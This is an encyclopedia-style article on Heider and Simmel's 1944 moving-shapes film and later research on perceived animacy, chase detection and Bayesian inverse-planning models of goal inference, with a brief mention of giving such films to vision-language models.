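# Animations of moving shapes as a test of theory of mind in people and in AI systems

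## The 1944 film and the ideas needed to discuss it

Animations of moving shapes are short silent films in which plain figures, usually triangles and circles, move around. Viewers tend to describe a chase, a fight, or a pair of friends locking a bully in his own house, and seldom mention paths and speeds. Psychologists use the films to study how people attribute goals, feelings and thoughts to others. Since 2000 they have also used them as a scored test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Researchers now give the same kind of film to AI systems. The work began with *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College in Massachusetts, showed one such film to 114 students and asked what they had seen.

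### The film

The film runs for about two and a half minutes and contains a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the figures from cardboard, laid them on a glass plate, and filmed them from below using a mirror, moving them slightly between exposures.

Heider and Simmel's list of the film's twelve scenes calls the rectangle a "house" and uses a few similar words because, they explained, a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and too hard to understand. In their description, the large triangle goes into the house and closes the door. The small triangle and the disc appear and move around near the door. The large triangle comes out, fights the small one and wins, and during the fight the disc moves into the house. The large triangle follows the disc in, shuts the door and chases it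 around inside until the small triangle opens the door. The disc comes out, and it and the small triangle close the door again. The large triangle then seems to try to get out and fails, while the other two circle around outside and touch several times. It finally opens the door and chases them twice around the house. After they leave the picture, the large triangle hits the walls of the house until the walls break.

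Most earlier research on how people perceive one another used faces and gestures, and asked whether viewers read the emotion correctly. Heider and Simmel instead showed a film without faces and studied how viewers' accounts of it depended on what moved where and when. They were not interested in whether the accounts were correct, so their film had no right answer. The people who later turned such films into tests had to supply one, and much of the trouble with those tests comes from this.

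### What the viewers wrote

The viewers were all undergraduate women, divided into three groups, and each saw the film twice. The first group, of 34, received the most neutral instruction, which was to "write down what happened in the picture." Thirty-three of them described the actions of living beings, mostly people, though in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. One viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, with a "large solid triangle" entering a rectangle and the other shapes moving "in circular motion". Near the end, however, she called the large triangle "he", which Heider and Simmel printed with an exclamation mark, and described it breaking through the sides after "finding no opening".

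The second group, of 36, was told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and then answered ten questions. Thirty-five used at least one word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Thirty-three wrote that the disc entered the house for protection or out of fear, and 22 called it a girl, a woman or feminine. Half the group explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. But these figures are weak evidence of what viewers do unprompted, because the questions supplied part of the interpretation. A student who has to answer "Why did the two triangles fight?" has already been told that there was a fight. The first group provides better evidence of spontaneous agreement, since every report but the geometric one included the fight, the large triangle's failure to get out of the house and the final chase.

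Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to the third group, of 44 viewers, with the same instruction to see the shapes as persons, and asked four of the ten questions. All but two viewers saw persons, but their stories varied so much that Heider and Simmel gave up on counting them. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner whose executioners walk away thinking he is safely locked in. In another, a man struggles with Woman, Evil and Fate. Viewers of the reversed film still readily saw agents, but they no longer agreed on who the agents were or what they wanted.

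Some of that agreement must then come from the order of events. When the large triangle reaches the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow. In the reversed film, they see the small triangle strike the large one. The door, however, never moves unless a shape is touching it, so viewers of both versions took the shape to be moving the door. Viewers' interpretation of one moment also depends on the moments around it. Taken alone, the disc's entry into the house is just a circle crossing a line. But of the 14 viewers in the first group who gave a cause for it, 11 wrote that the disc was hiding or running for shelter, two that the large triangle pushed it in, and one that it wanted to get away from the large triangle.

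### Alive, with a goal, with thoughts

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" 34 years after the film, in a study of a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah. They showed her videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They defined having a theory of mind as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict what others will do. They also saw that the ability might come in parts. An animal could understand what the actor wanted without inferring what he knew, which they called "a theory of mind restricted to purpose". The most complex inferences are nested inside one another, as in "Mary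 knows that John thinks he will win", and people become uncomfortable at about four steps.

A single movement can show how these attributions differ. A triangle follows a circle across a screen, some way behind it, and turns whenever the circle turns. A viewer may report only that. If she adds that the triangle is alive, or moves by itself, she reports perceived animacy but has not yet given the triangle a goal. "The triangle is trying to catch the circle" is goal attribution. It treats the movement as aimed at an outcome, so the viewer should expect the triangle to cut the corner when the circle doubles back. It leaves open whether the triangle thinks anything about the circle. "The triangle is hanging back so that the circle will think it has given up" is mental-state attribution, which means crediting a mover with thoughts or feelings, or with trying to change those of another. This example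 is nested, because it gives the triangle a thought about the circle's thoughts. The viewer should now expect the triangle to stay back until the circle slows down.

The path on the screen doesn't determine which of these descriptions is right, and it may not even determine what goal a shape has. Heider and Simmel pointed out that when one thing moves behind another, the viewer sees chasing if she takes the movement to start with the one at the back, and leading if she takes it to start with the one in front. For example, we see a dog behind a rabbit as chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one as following it. The reversed film provided a small natural test, because the small triangle and the disc went around the house behind the large triangle. Nine viewers made clear which shape they thought started that movement. Four saw the pair chasing the large triangle, which they described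 as timid, cowardly, cautious or guilty of something. Five saw the large triangle leading the pair, and described it as, for example, a bully luring the others indoors or a businessman showing off a house.

In the usual account, the attributions also build on one another. *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* (2026) treats animacy as necessary but not sufficient for seeing a social interaction, because a lone dot can look alive without interacting with anything. To keep animacy from confounding the results, the experimenters told all viewers that the dots were children in a park. *The rediscovery of Fritz Heider's early social cognition* (2025) goes further, claiming that a viewer must take something for a person before she can perceive its mental states.

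Developmental psychologists disagree about whether understanding an action's goal already involves attributing mental states, as Torabian and Grossman (2023) describe in *When shapes are more than shapes*. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra hold that infants first understand action through goals, obstacles and efficient routes, without attributing mental states, and come to understand beliefs and desires later. Rebecca Saxe and her colleagues accept the same order of development but count both stages as mentalistic. Premack and Woodruff's phrase about purpose is closer to Saxe's view. A test that gives credit for "the triangle is chasing the circle" tests theory of mind on Saxe's view, but something simpler on Gergely and Csibra's. Treating goal attribution and mental-state attribution separately avoids choosing between these views in advance.

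### "The triangle is angry"

*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (Datteri, 2024) examines what people commit themselves to when they attribute mental states, mainly to robots, and then applies the question to Heider and Simmel's film. A viewer who writes that the triangle is angry could mean literally that a piece of cardboard has feelings, which Datteri considers possible but implausible. She could mean that the triangle is angry in the story, as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in Conan Doyle's stories. She could mean that something non-mental about the triangle, perhaps the way it keeps hitting the walls, makes "angry" a reasonable word for it, unlike "contented". Or she could be assuming for the moment that the triangle is angry because this helps her predict what will happen next.

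Datteri finds the story reading intuitively plausible, and some of the 1944 reports support it. One student called her characters "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt" and apologised for not catching their exact conversation. She was enjoying herself and knew she was making it up. Heider and Simmel's own scene list, which includes a house and a fight, is a clear case of the convenient manner of speaking, because they told the reader why they were using such terms.

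The philosophical dispute is over the word "attribute". Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who study how people interact with robots, hold that people can attribute mental states to a robot or a cartoon without taking any position on whether those states are real. Datteri replies that to attribute a state to something is to believe that it has that state. He argues that people can speak non-literally, but that it is unclear what believing something non-literally would mean. By his definition, hardly anyone has ever attributed anger to a triangle. He allows that a different analysis of attribution could make Thellman and Ziemke's view defensible. Psychologists who score people's descriptions of these films use the word more loosely, to cover any mental state a person describes a shape as having.

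For testing, the looser use seems defensible. A person who is only telling a story still has to work out which feeling would fit the movement, and that is the skill being tested. A bigger problem is that people's wording also changes for reasons that have little to do with this skill. In *Children's Perception of Animacy* (Hofrichter, Mueller and Rutherford, 2021), children aged five to nine described interacting shapes under different instructions. The five-year-olds used significantly more animate statements when the instructions encouraged them to, while the older children were less affected. Adults may leave out the mental part, so someone who writes "chasing" may also have thought "furious". In *Neural Representations of Social Interactivity* (Torabian, Pyles and colleagues, 2025), 79 students labelled a hundred short shape animations, and their labels slightly favoured visible actions,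 such as chasing or arguing, over feelings and thoughts.

### New films and their appeal as tests

Decades of research relied on the original black-and-white film, so it was unclear how much of the effect was specific to that film. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020), in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, made 32 new colour animations with various social plots, asked 66 people to write narratives about them, and coded the narratives for different kinds of social attribution. The viewers again spontaneously attributed social meaning to the shapes. Brown, Heck and Chabris (2023), in *The Social Shapes Test as a Self-Administered, Online Measure of Social Intelligence*, report that the clips last 13 to 23 seconds, far shorter than the original, and that their plots include helping, comforting, deceiving and playing as well as conflict.

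The replication also compared its results with those in Klin's *Attributing social meaning to ambiguous visual stimuli in higher-functioning autism* (2000), which had turned the 1944 film into a scored narrative task. Some able people with autism passed fairly advanced theory-of-mind tests but still struggled in everyday social life, so Klin wanted a task with fewer features that might help someone pass without helping them outside the laboratory. On his theory-of-mind measures, scores for the new clips overlapped with those he had reported for the original film.

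Ratajska and colleagues mainly add variation to the 1944 result. Their viewers differed in how many social attributions they made, and their clips differed in how many they drew out. A test needs viewers to differ, so the 1944 film, which 33 of 34 people described in terms of living beings, is a good demonstration but a poor way of telling those people apart. Ratajska and colleagues' result does not show that a film needs a plot to produce a story, since all their clips had one. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) used 30-second cartoons without a script, in which three to nine items moved according to a simple set of rules. Observers wrote short narratives for those as well, though nobody could mark the narratives against an intended story because there was none.

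Moving shapes appeal to test makers because they have no faces, speech or human bodies. Those all carry clues of their own, and a viewer can interpret them well or badly for reasons unrelated to working out what somebody wants. Brown and colleagues point out that many rival tests require reading or a knowledge of uncommon words for emotions, so a strong vocabulary can hide weak social understanding. Shapes also lack obvious cues to culture or gender, although the 22 students who took a cardboard disc for a woman suggest that viewers can supply their own. Torabian and Grossman note that researchers can use the films with adults, children and other animals because the films need no reading and show no particular species. The advantage shrinks when viewers have to give a written or spoken description, because their scores then also depend on verbal ability and the scorer's judgement.

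Researchers now show such films to AI systems too. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) adapted the Frith–Happé animations, a later set of clips with two triangles, for vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. It compares the models with human results but does not use those results to diagnose a machine. That caution is sensible, because "the large triangle is tricking the small one" could come from an inference about goals and beliefs, or from a shortcut, meaning a surface regularity in the movement that yields the right words without that inference. The same doubt applies, less obviously, to people. This leaves open what anyone can conclude about an observer, human or artificial, from its description of such a film.

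## Which movements make a shape look alive

Researchers can learn about observers from their descriptions of such films only if they know which features of the movement prompted the descriptions. Heider and Simmel's film makes this hard to tell, because speed, direction, contact and timing all change together. Later researchers reduced the display to a few shapes and changed one property at a time.

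Perceived animacy is the impression that a moving thing is alive or moves itself. Vision scientists often use the term more broadly. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023), a review of the field, applies it to everything from self-movement to fear, curiosity and aggressive intent. The narrow sense makes it easier to distinguish animacy from perceived causation, the impression that one thing makes another move.

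### From collisions to escapes

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published the classic experiments on perceived causation in 1946. In his basic display, a black square moves at constant speed towards a stationary red square and stops when they touch. The red square immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. Viewers see the black square knock the red one forward, which Michotte called the launching effect. If the black square keeps moving after contact and the two travel together, viewers see it push or carry the red one. Michotte made most of his displays by painting lines on paper discs and rotating them behind a narrow slit, which showed only a short piece of each line at a time.

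Neither square looks alive in the launching display. The red one seems passive, as if the black one's blow made it move. White (2025) points out in *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality* that this impression doesn't match the physics. Colliding objects exert equal and opposite forces, so it is just as true that the red square stops the black one, but viewers don't mention this when they describe what they saw.

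The impression weakens as the pause between the contact and the red square's departure gets longer, and Michotte reported that it disappeared when the pause exceeded about 140 milliseconds. Leaving a gap between the squares, so that the black one stops short, can also weaken it. These limits are uncertain, because in many of Michotte's experiments the only observers were Michotte or Michotte and two experienced colleagues, and later studies of delays and gaps have produced quite different results. White repeated 14 of the experiments with naive participants, and his results for delay also differed from Michotte's. Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people who had not yet seen a standard launch gave displays with gaps and delays high ratings for causation, and that these ratings fell once they had seen one.

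Changing the speeds can make the red square look alive. When it leaves about twice as fast as the black square arrived, viewers sometimes see it as moving by its own power, as if the contact had only set it off. Michotte called this triggering and found it surprising, even comic. In 1968 Gaetano Kanizsa and Giovanni Vicario made the second square much faster still and had it start before the first reached it. Viewers spontaneously described it as running away from the approaching square, to avoid it or "because afraid". Two squares can suggest a collision, a thing that moves itself or a frightened creature, depending only on when the second square leaves and how fast. Viewers who describe the square as afraid go well beyond perceiving it as alive, since fear is a mental state.

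### One shape alone

Starting to move without being touched is perhaps the most obvious sign of life. Michotte showed viewers a rectangle that stretched and contracted as it advanced, and they described an animal crawling. But the rectangle also changed shape, so their impression can't be attributed to the start of the movement alone. In 2016, Elisa Di Giorgio and colleagues came closer to isolating the start of movement in a study of newborn babies. When the babies could see an object start moving by itself, they looked at it differently from an object that something else had set in motion. When the object came out from behind a screen already moving, they showed no preference. Newly hatched chicks are also sensitive to objects moving by themselves. These results show that the start of a movement matters very early in life, though we cannot tell from a baby's looking preference whether an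 object looks alive to her.

An object can also look alive when it keeps moving in a way that an inert object could not. Paul Szego and Mel Rutherford found that when dots moved in a straight line at constant speed, viewers saw the faster ones as more animate, even when the difference in speed was an illusion. Szego and Rutherford suggested that friction would slow an inert object on a surface, so a dot that keeps up its speed must have its own source of power. In a later experiment, viewers also judged rising dots to be animate more often than falling dots moving at the same speed. A falling disc can seem to jump rather than bounce if it comes back up with more energy than a real bounce would allow, especially if it does so several times.

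Tremoulet and Feldman (2000), in *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object*, tested how changes of speed and direction affect whether a shape looks alive. A single rigid shape crossed a uniform field and, partway across, changed speed and direction at the same moment. The field contained nothing for it to hit, follow or avoid. Viewers rated the shape as more alive the more its speed changed and the more sharply it turned. One sudden change was enough to produce the impression, so perceived animacy does not require a story or a second character.

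The same experiment separately tested the effect of a shape's alignment with its path. An elongated shape can travel along its long axis, as a fish does, or at an angle to it. A round dot has no long axis, so it cannot provide this cue. Tremoulet and Feldman found that the ratings depended on the alignment as well as on the size of the changes. Inexperienced newborn chicks also prefer objects that move along their long axis. Unlike the triangles, the disc in Heider and Simmel's film could not provide this cue, but viewers had no trouble treating it as a person.

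A shape's surroundings can strengthen or weaken the impression that it is alive. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) placed a second, stationary object at different points near the moving one, where it could serve as prey, a predator or an obstacle.

The effect on the ratings was small but reliable, and clearest when the object stood where a goal or prey would be. An obstacle could suppress the impression that the dot was alive. If the dot changed speed or direction just as it reached a stationary rectangle, viewers tended not to see the change as deliberate, because the rectangle could also explain it.

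In these experiments, ratings of animacy rose and fell with viewers' readiness to see the movement as intentional. Tremoulet and Feldman concluded that seeing something as alive involves, and may even require, crediting it with some minimal mental capacity. That would reverse the usual order, in which animacy comes first and goals later. The evidence better supports the claim that the two are involved with each other than the claim that one requires the other, because the same change of direction could raise both ratings.

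### Two shapes that respond to each other

When two shapes are on the screen, the timing of one's movements relative to the other's becomes a cue. Bassili (1976), in *Temporal and spatial contingencies in the perception of social events*, showed 40 undergraduates five computer-generated films designed to separate this timing from the directions in which the figures moved. The first film simulated a chase, in which one figure headed for the path of the other, which then turned away. The other films varied how closely in time the figures' changes of direction followed one another and whether those changes moved the figures together or apart.

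The figures did not have to touch for the students to see an interaction. Timing largely determined whether the students saw one, while the spatial pattern determined what kind they saw, such as approach or avoidance. This fits the responses to the reversed version of the 1944 film, in which viewers still saw characters responding to one another but disagreed about what the characters were doing.

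Whether a pause makes a shape look alive can depend on what another shape does. In a 1961 experiment, a shape that stopped and then went on looked animate only if a second shape crossed its path during the stop. Viewers then saw the first shape as waiting. The stop was identical in both cases, so the first shape's speed alone could not predict the difference. Direction also matters. In a 2018 experiment with small black squares, a square looked more alive when it moved away from another moving square than when it moved towards it, possibly because people are especially sensitive to signs of threat.

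### Finding a chase in a crowd

A person who reports a chase is attributing a goal to a shape as well as seeing it as alive, although vision scientists usually study the two together. One drawback of asking viewers to rate chasing is that they can work out from the path what the experimenter had in mind. In 2009 Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl therefore designed a chasing task with right and wrong answers.

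Viewers watched displays of moving discs that all had the same colour and shape. In some displays one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", while the rest moved about as distractors. Viewers had to decide whether there was a chase, and they could only tell from how the wolf moved in relation to the sheep.

The experimenters then varied what they called chasing subtlety, the largest angle allowed between the wolf's heading and a straight line to the sheep. At 0° the wolf always heads directly for the sheep. At 30° each new heading can fall anywhere within 30° to either side of that line. At 90° the wolf can move at right angles to that line, and beyond 90° it sometimes moves away from the sheep.

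Detection fell steeply as the angle grew. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, viewers could not detect the chase above 30°, even though the wolf was still pursuing the sheep quite effectively. The wolf's progress declines much more slowly than people's ability to notice the chase. A wolf that moves at an angle θ to the straight line towards a distant, stationary sheep approaches it at cos θ times its speed. If every heading within the permitted angle *s* is equally likely, the average approach speed is sin *s* / *s* times the wolf's full speed, with *s* in radians. This is 95% of full speed at 30°, 83% at 60° and 64% at 90°.

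Viewers seem to rely on something closer to a direct heading, kept up over time, than simply on how fast the gap closed or how strongly the two paths were correlated. Gao and colleagues also let people steer the sheep and try not to get caught. This measures what information people can use while they play, and it doesn't depend on how they would describe the display. Players escaped more successfully when the shapes were darts, which point in a direction, than when they were discs.

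The 30° limit describes how well people detect one kind of chase and may not hold for others. Real pursuers may cut corners, hang back or lie in wait. In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, Ji, Ward and Green (2023) note that most research on chasing has used a simple heat-seeking program, and they tested several other approaches. As their title indicates, more realistic and complex chases also lead people to see intention.

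### Shapes that only point

The advantage of darts over discs raised the possibility that pointing alone suggests pursuit. Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl tested this in 2010. They filled a display with darts that moved at random but kept turning to point at one moving disc. Viewers nevertheless saw the darts as a pack closing in on its prey, so the illusion is called the wolfpack effect.

In Tremoulet and Feldman's displays, a shape looked more alive when it pointed in the direction it was moving, whereas the wolfpack darts point at a target while moving in a different direction. Facing a target is therefore a separate cue, and a strong one, since it makes the darts appear to chase the target even though their paths contain no pursuit.

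People also became worse at detecting a real pursuer when the darts pointed at the disc. When they steered a disc themselves, they avoided the darts that pointed at it. Any film whose characters are triangles can provide this cue, so a viewer who describes a pursuit may be responding to where a triangle points as well as to how it moves.

### When "moving independently" becomes "chasing"

The experiments described so far mostly compare averages across viewers. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Rekha Varrier, Emily Finn and colleagues measured how much evidence of a chase each person needs, using displays that varied in small steps. The displays showed two plain circles, one black and one grey, so that neither could face the other. A program made one circle chase the other, which fled when its pursuer came near and otherwise wandered.

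The program varied the pursuer's accuracy in seven equal steps. The experimenters converted Gao's subtlety angle into "chase directness", which equals (180° − subtlety) / 180°. At a directness of 1 the pursuer always heads straight for its target, and at 0 it can head in any direction. Each of 312 participants watched 84 six-second animations, 12 at each step. After each one they moved a slider between "moving independently" and "chasing", then picked the circle that was doing the chasing.

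Ratings moved towards "chasing" by an estimated 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 as directness increased from the lowest step to the highest. For most people, an S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, with little change at the two ends and a steeper rise between them. People also became better at picking out the pursuer, so they were not just labelling busy displays as chases.

A more direct pursuer also stays closer to its target. Distance affected the ratings, but directness still had a sizeable effect after the experimenters accounted for distance. They also tested whether people were merely noticing that one circle turned whenever the other did. They showed 308 other people animations in which the pursuer followed an invisible target, while the visible second circle copied that target's movements rotated by 180°. Both visible circles still changed direction together,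 but neither was chasing the other. In these animations the ratings fell slightly as directness increased, while in the real chases they rose. This refines Bassili's result, because coordinated timing did not look like a chase unless the turns also led one circle towards the other.

The experimenters used each person's curve to calculate a switch point, the directness at which the rating crossed the middle of the scale. The lower the switch point, the less directly the pursuer had to approach for that person to see a chase. Eleven of the 312 participants gave ratings on the "chasing" side even at the lowest step, where the pursuer could head in any direction. No participant stayed on the "independent" side at every step.

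These differences persisted when 240 of the participants returned about ten weeks later and rated new animations. A person's curve from one session generally predicted their ratings in the other better than everyone else's average curve did. The advantage was modest, but the switch points and the other main measures had moderate to good reliability. People who reported fewer communication difficulties, were more extraverted and were less agreeable tended to see chases more readily. These links are of little use for judging any one person, and the study included no clinical groups.

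In a further experiment, 319 people watched two circles wander and then charge at each other at one of seven speeds, and rated the encounter between "playing" and "fighting". Faster charges looked more like fighting. The ratings rose in a roughly straight line, without the S-shape, so there was no narrow range of speeds in which play turned into a fight. Another 279 people did both tasks, and their answers in one were mostly poor predictors of their answers in the other. The strongest correlation, 0.44, was between how much of the slider people used in each task, which may partly reflect how willing they were to give extreme answers.

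The switch point marks the change from a non-social to a social reading, not the point where the circles begin to look alive. The experimenters had told everyone that the circles were children, and the slider offered chasing as one of two options. Pilot participants who described the animations in their own words shifted in the same direction, so the scale probably did not create the whole effect.

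### Do people see animacy or infer it?

Psychologists disagree about whether people see that a shape is alive, as they see that it is red, or see only its movement and quickly judge that it is alive. Scholl and other supporters of the perceptual view think that the visual system detects animacy and causation directly, with little influence from beliefs. Their opponents think that vision provides only paths, speeds and distances, which viewers then interpret using what they remember about animals and people. Both sides accept that the impression is vivid and feels effortless, but this doesn't settle the question, because many mental processes outside vision are also fast and involuntary. Fluent readers, for example, can't help understanding a word they see.

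The best evidence for direct perception concerns causation. White describes experiments in which a flickering pattern shown to one eye temporarily hides a display shown to the other. Launching displays reached awareness sooner than similar displays without a causal impression, although viewers only had to report seeing anything at all. He notes that people may have been readier to report one kind of display than the other. Adaptation is harder to explain as a judgement, because looking at launches in one part of the visual field changes what people see there, and a belief about collisions should not be tied to a location on the retina. Infants of about six months also respond differently to launches and to similar displays without a causal impression.

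None of this automatically carries over to animacy. The argument for animacy rests on studies of newborns and chicks, on the large effects of tiny changes in a display, and on shapes still looking alive to people who know they are only shapes. The wolfpack effect adds behavioural evidence, since the darts interfered with a task that people were trying to do well. This rules out the idea that people merely describe the shapes as alive. It is weaker evidence that the impression comes from vision, because a quick, mistaken judgement that the darts were hunting could also interfere with the task.

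Visual search experiments give the other side some support. A red dot among green ones "pops out", meaning that people find it about equally fast however many green dots there are. But in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each additional object slowed the search for a chase, and did so twice as much as it slowed a search for objects of the same colour. The experimenters concluded that people have to search through the objects with effort, a few at a time. This is evidence against a detector that scans the whole scene automatically, but it does not show that people recognise chasing by judgement rather than by sight, because people also need attention to find many things they plainly see, such as a particular letter on a crowded page.

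In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (2019), Gao, Baker and colleagues combine the two accounts in a computational model. One process searches the whole display at once for movements that might be directed at a goal. Another selects among these and infers the mover's intention. If this is roughly right, animacy is both seen and judged, at different stages. The model would also explain why people respond to a simple cue such as a direct heading but still need time and attention to find a chase.

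Individual differences fit either view. Researchers have long cited the agreement between viewers as a sign that animacy is perceptual, but the stable differences between people's switch points weaken that argument. Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) report in *Chasing the supernatural* that the perception of animacy from motion is related to people's spiritual experiences. However, someone who sees agents everywhere and someone who is merely quick to say "chasing" could give identical ratings on a slider.

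Varrier, Finn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a "blindfold test", in which some people watch the animations and others only read descriptions of them. If both groups give the same ratings, the ratings may reflect general reasoning about chases rather than seeing one. They expect the groups to agree on the clearest cases, because anyone who reads that one circle headed straight for another will call it a chase. They expect the groups to differ at the middle steps, where subtle features of the movement would help those watching. If they are right, the clearest clips are the least useful for testing whether a person saw the chase or inferred it.

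## How an observer can infer a shape's goal

If viewers infer a chase, the most fully developed explanation of how they do it is inverse planning, which means inferring a shape's goal by working out which goal would make its movement a sensible plan. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out how to move. Because inverse planning is a calculation, researchers can run it on the same films that people watch and compare its answers with theirs.

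### A shape between two goals

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the shape has a particular goal, given the path it took. P(goal) is the prior, or how likely that goal seemed before the shape moved. P(path | goal) is the probability that a shape with that goal would take that path. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every goal she is considering and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

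P(path | goal) is the difficult term because it requires a theory of how shapes with goals behave. The usual assumption is that a shape mostly does what best serves its goal but sometimes does something else. Suppose a shape is on a line between goal A on the left and goal B on the right, and the observer considers the two goals equally likely. A step towards the shape's goal has a weight of exp(β), and a step away from it has a weight of exp(−β). The probability of each step is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. β measures how reliably the shape pursues its goal. At β = 0 the shape steps at random, and at high values it almost never steps the wrong way.

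With β = 1, the shape steps towards its goal 88% of the time. The probability that it takes two steps towards B is about 0.78 (0.88 squared) if it wants B, and about 0.014 (0.12 squared) if it wants A. After two such steps, the probability that it wants B is therefore 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.014), or about 0.98.

An erratic shape with β = 0.2 steps towards its goal only 60% of the time. The same two steps have a probability of 0.36 if its goal is B and 0.16 if its goal is A, so the probability that its goal is B is only about 0.69. The observer would need to see ten steps towards B to be as confident as she was after two steps by the reliable shape. Her conclusion depends on both what the shape does and how competent she thinks it is.

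The result also depends on her prior. If she had started by thinking that A was nine times as likely as B, the two steps would raise her probability for B to about 0.86 for the reliable shape but only 0.20 for the erratic one.

This is one possible explanation for why people rely so much on a direct heading when they look for a chase. Few goals other than catching the sheep would make a wolf run straight at it, whereas a wolf that approaches at a wide angle could be heading for several of the other discs.

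In an example this simple, a rule such as "its goal is whatever it is moving towards" would work nearly as well as Bayes' rule. The difference is clearer when there are obstacles. A shape trapped in a corner may have to run towards its pursuer, because the only way out is past it. A rule that equates fleeing with moving away would not count this as fleeing. Inverse planning can still identify the goal as escape, because a good plan for escaping that corner starts with a move towards the pursuer.

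### Helping and hindering

Some goals concern another agent's goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such goals. Its films showed two agents, Small and Large, in a maze with a flower and a tree. Small wanted to reach either the flower or the tree. Large might also want to reach one of them, or it might want to help or hinder Small. Large could push Small and, in half of the films, move a boulder. Large's moves always worked, while Small's failed about 40% of the time.

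In the model, each agent receives a reward for being at its goal, or in some versions near it, and pays a cost for every action. Moving costs 1 and staying put costs 0.1. An agent usually chooses the action with the best expected total of future rewards and costs, with β again controlling how often it does something else. A Large agent with a social goal has this reward:

Large's reward = ρ × (Small's expected reward) − cost of Large's action

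Large helps Small if ρ is positive, because it then gains when Small does well, and hinders Small if ρ is negative, because it then gains when Small does badly. The size of ρ sets how much Large cares about Small compared with its own effort. To work out Small's expected reward, Large needs a model of what Small wants and will do next, but Small treats Large as moving more or less at random.

Moving a boulder, pushing Small onto the flower and stepping out of Small's way all count as helping if they improve Small's prospects, because the formula doesn't specify actions such as pushing or blocking. An observer using the model infers both agents' goals together, so she doesn't need to know in advance what Small wants.

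Ullman and colleagues made 96 clips from 24 such films by stopping each film at three different points and also keeping the full version. Twenty adults watched the clips and, after each one, chose one of four goals for Large: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping Small or hindering Small. The experimenters compared these answers with the inverse planning model and with a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as Large's distance from Small and whether Large was getting closer to the flower. They fitted the weights of the cues to the participants' average answers.

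Overall, the two models matched people about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues. The difference appears when the goals are separated:

| Goal attributed to Large | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues were slightly better for objects and clearly worse for social goals. They could show that Large had some social goal, but helping and hindering often came out about equally likely when people were nearly certain which it was. This makes sense because Large has to come close to Small both to push it along and to block its way. Helping and hindering differ in their effect on Small's chances of reaching its goal.

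The cue model also adapted badly to new situations. When the experimenters fitted it to films without a boulder and tested it on films with one, its correlation with people's answers fell to 0.42. The reverse test gave 0.36. The model left out heading, angle and acceleration, which don't apply to figures that move square by square through a maze but strongly affect what people see in smoother films. The experiment therefore shows that distances and changes in distance are not enough to tell help from hindrance, but it is only weak evidence against accounts that use a richer set of visual features.

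People and the inverse planning model favoured the same goal in 23 of 24 cases after the complete films, but sometimes disagreed earlier on. In one film, Small is about to enter the room with the flower when Large comes up from behind, pushes it one step forward and goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because Small was so close to the flower that a helpful Large could have saved effort by staying put. People seem to give credit for a kind gesture even when it makes little difference. Ullman and colleagues mention a related limitation of the model. People often help others towards goals they are very unlikely to reach, but a Large agent in the model helps only if Small has some chance of a worthwhile reward.

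### What the shape believes and what kind of mind it has

The participants in the maze experiment knew that both agents could see the whole maze, so they never had to consider what an agent believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that agents can see their whole environment. Its model, called Bayesian theory of mind, uses an agent's movements to jointly infer what the agent wants, believes and can see.

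For example, suppose a triangle passes a red square, continues to the end of a wall, looks around the corner and goes back to the red square. The detour looks like a mistake unless the observer allows that the triangle didn't know what was behind the wall. She can then infer that it was hoping for something better than the red square, saw that it wasn't there and settled for the square. This inference goes beyond goal attribution, since it depends on what the triangle thought it might find. Working out whether a shape wants the flower or the tree requires only the simpler understanding of action that Gergely and Csibra credit to infants.

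An observer may also be unsure whether a shape has any goals or beliefs at all. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference* (2020), treat this as a choice between models of different kinds of mind. Under each model, some movements are more likely than others, and the observer favours the models that best predict what she saw. In their experiment, people watched a few seconds of video in the style of Heider and Simmel and, when asked, accurately inferred what the agent could represent in its mind.

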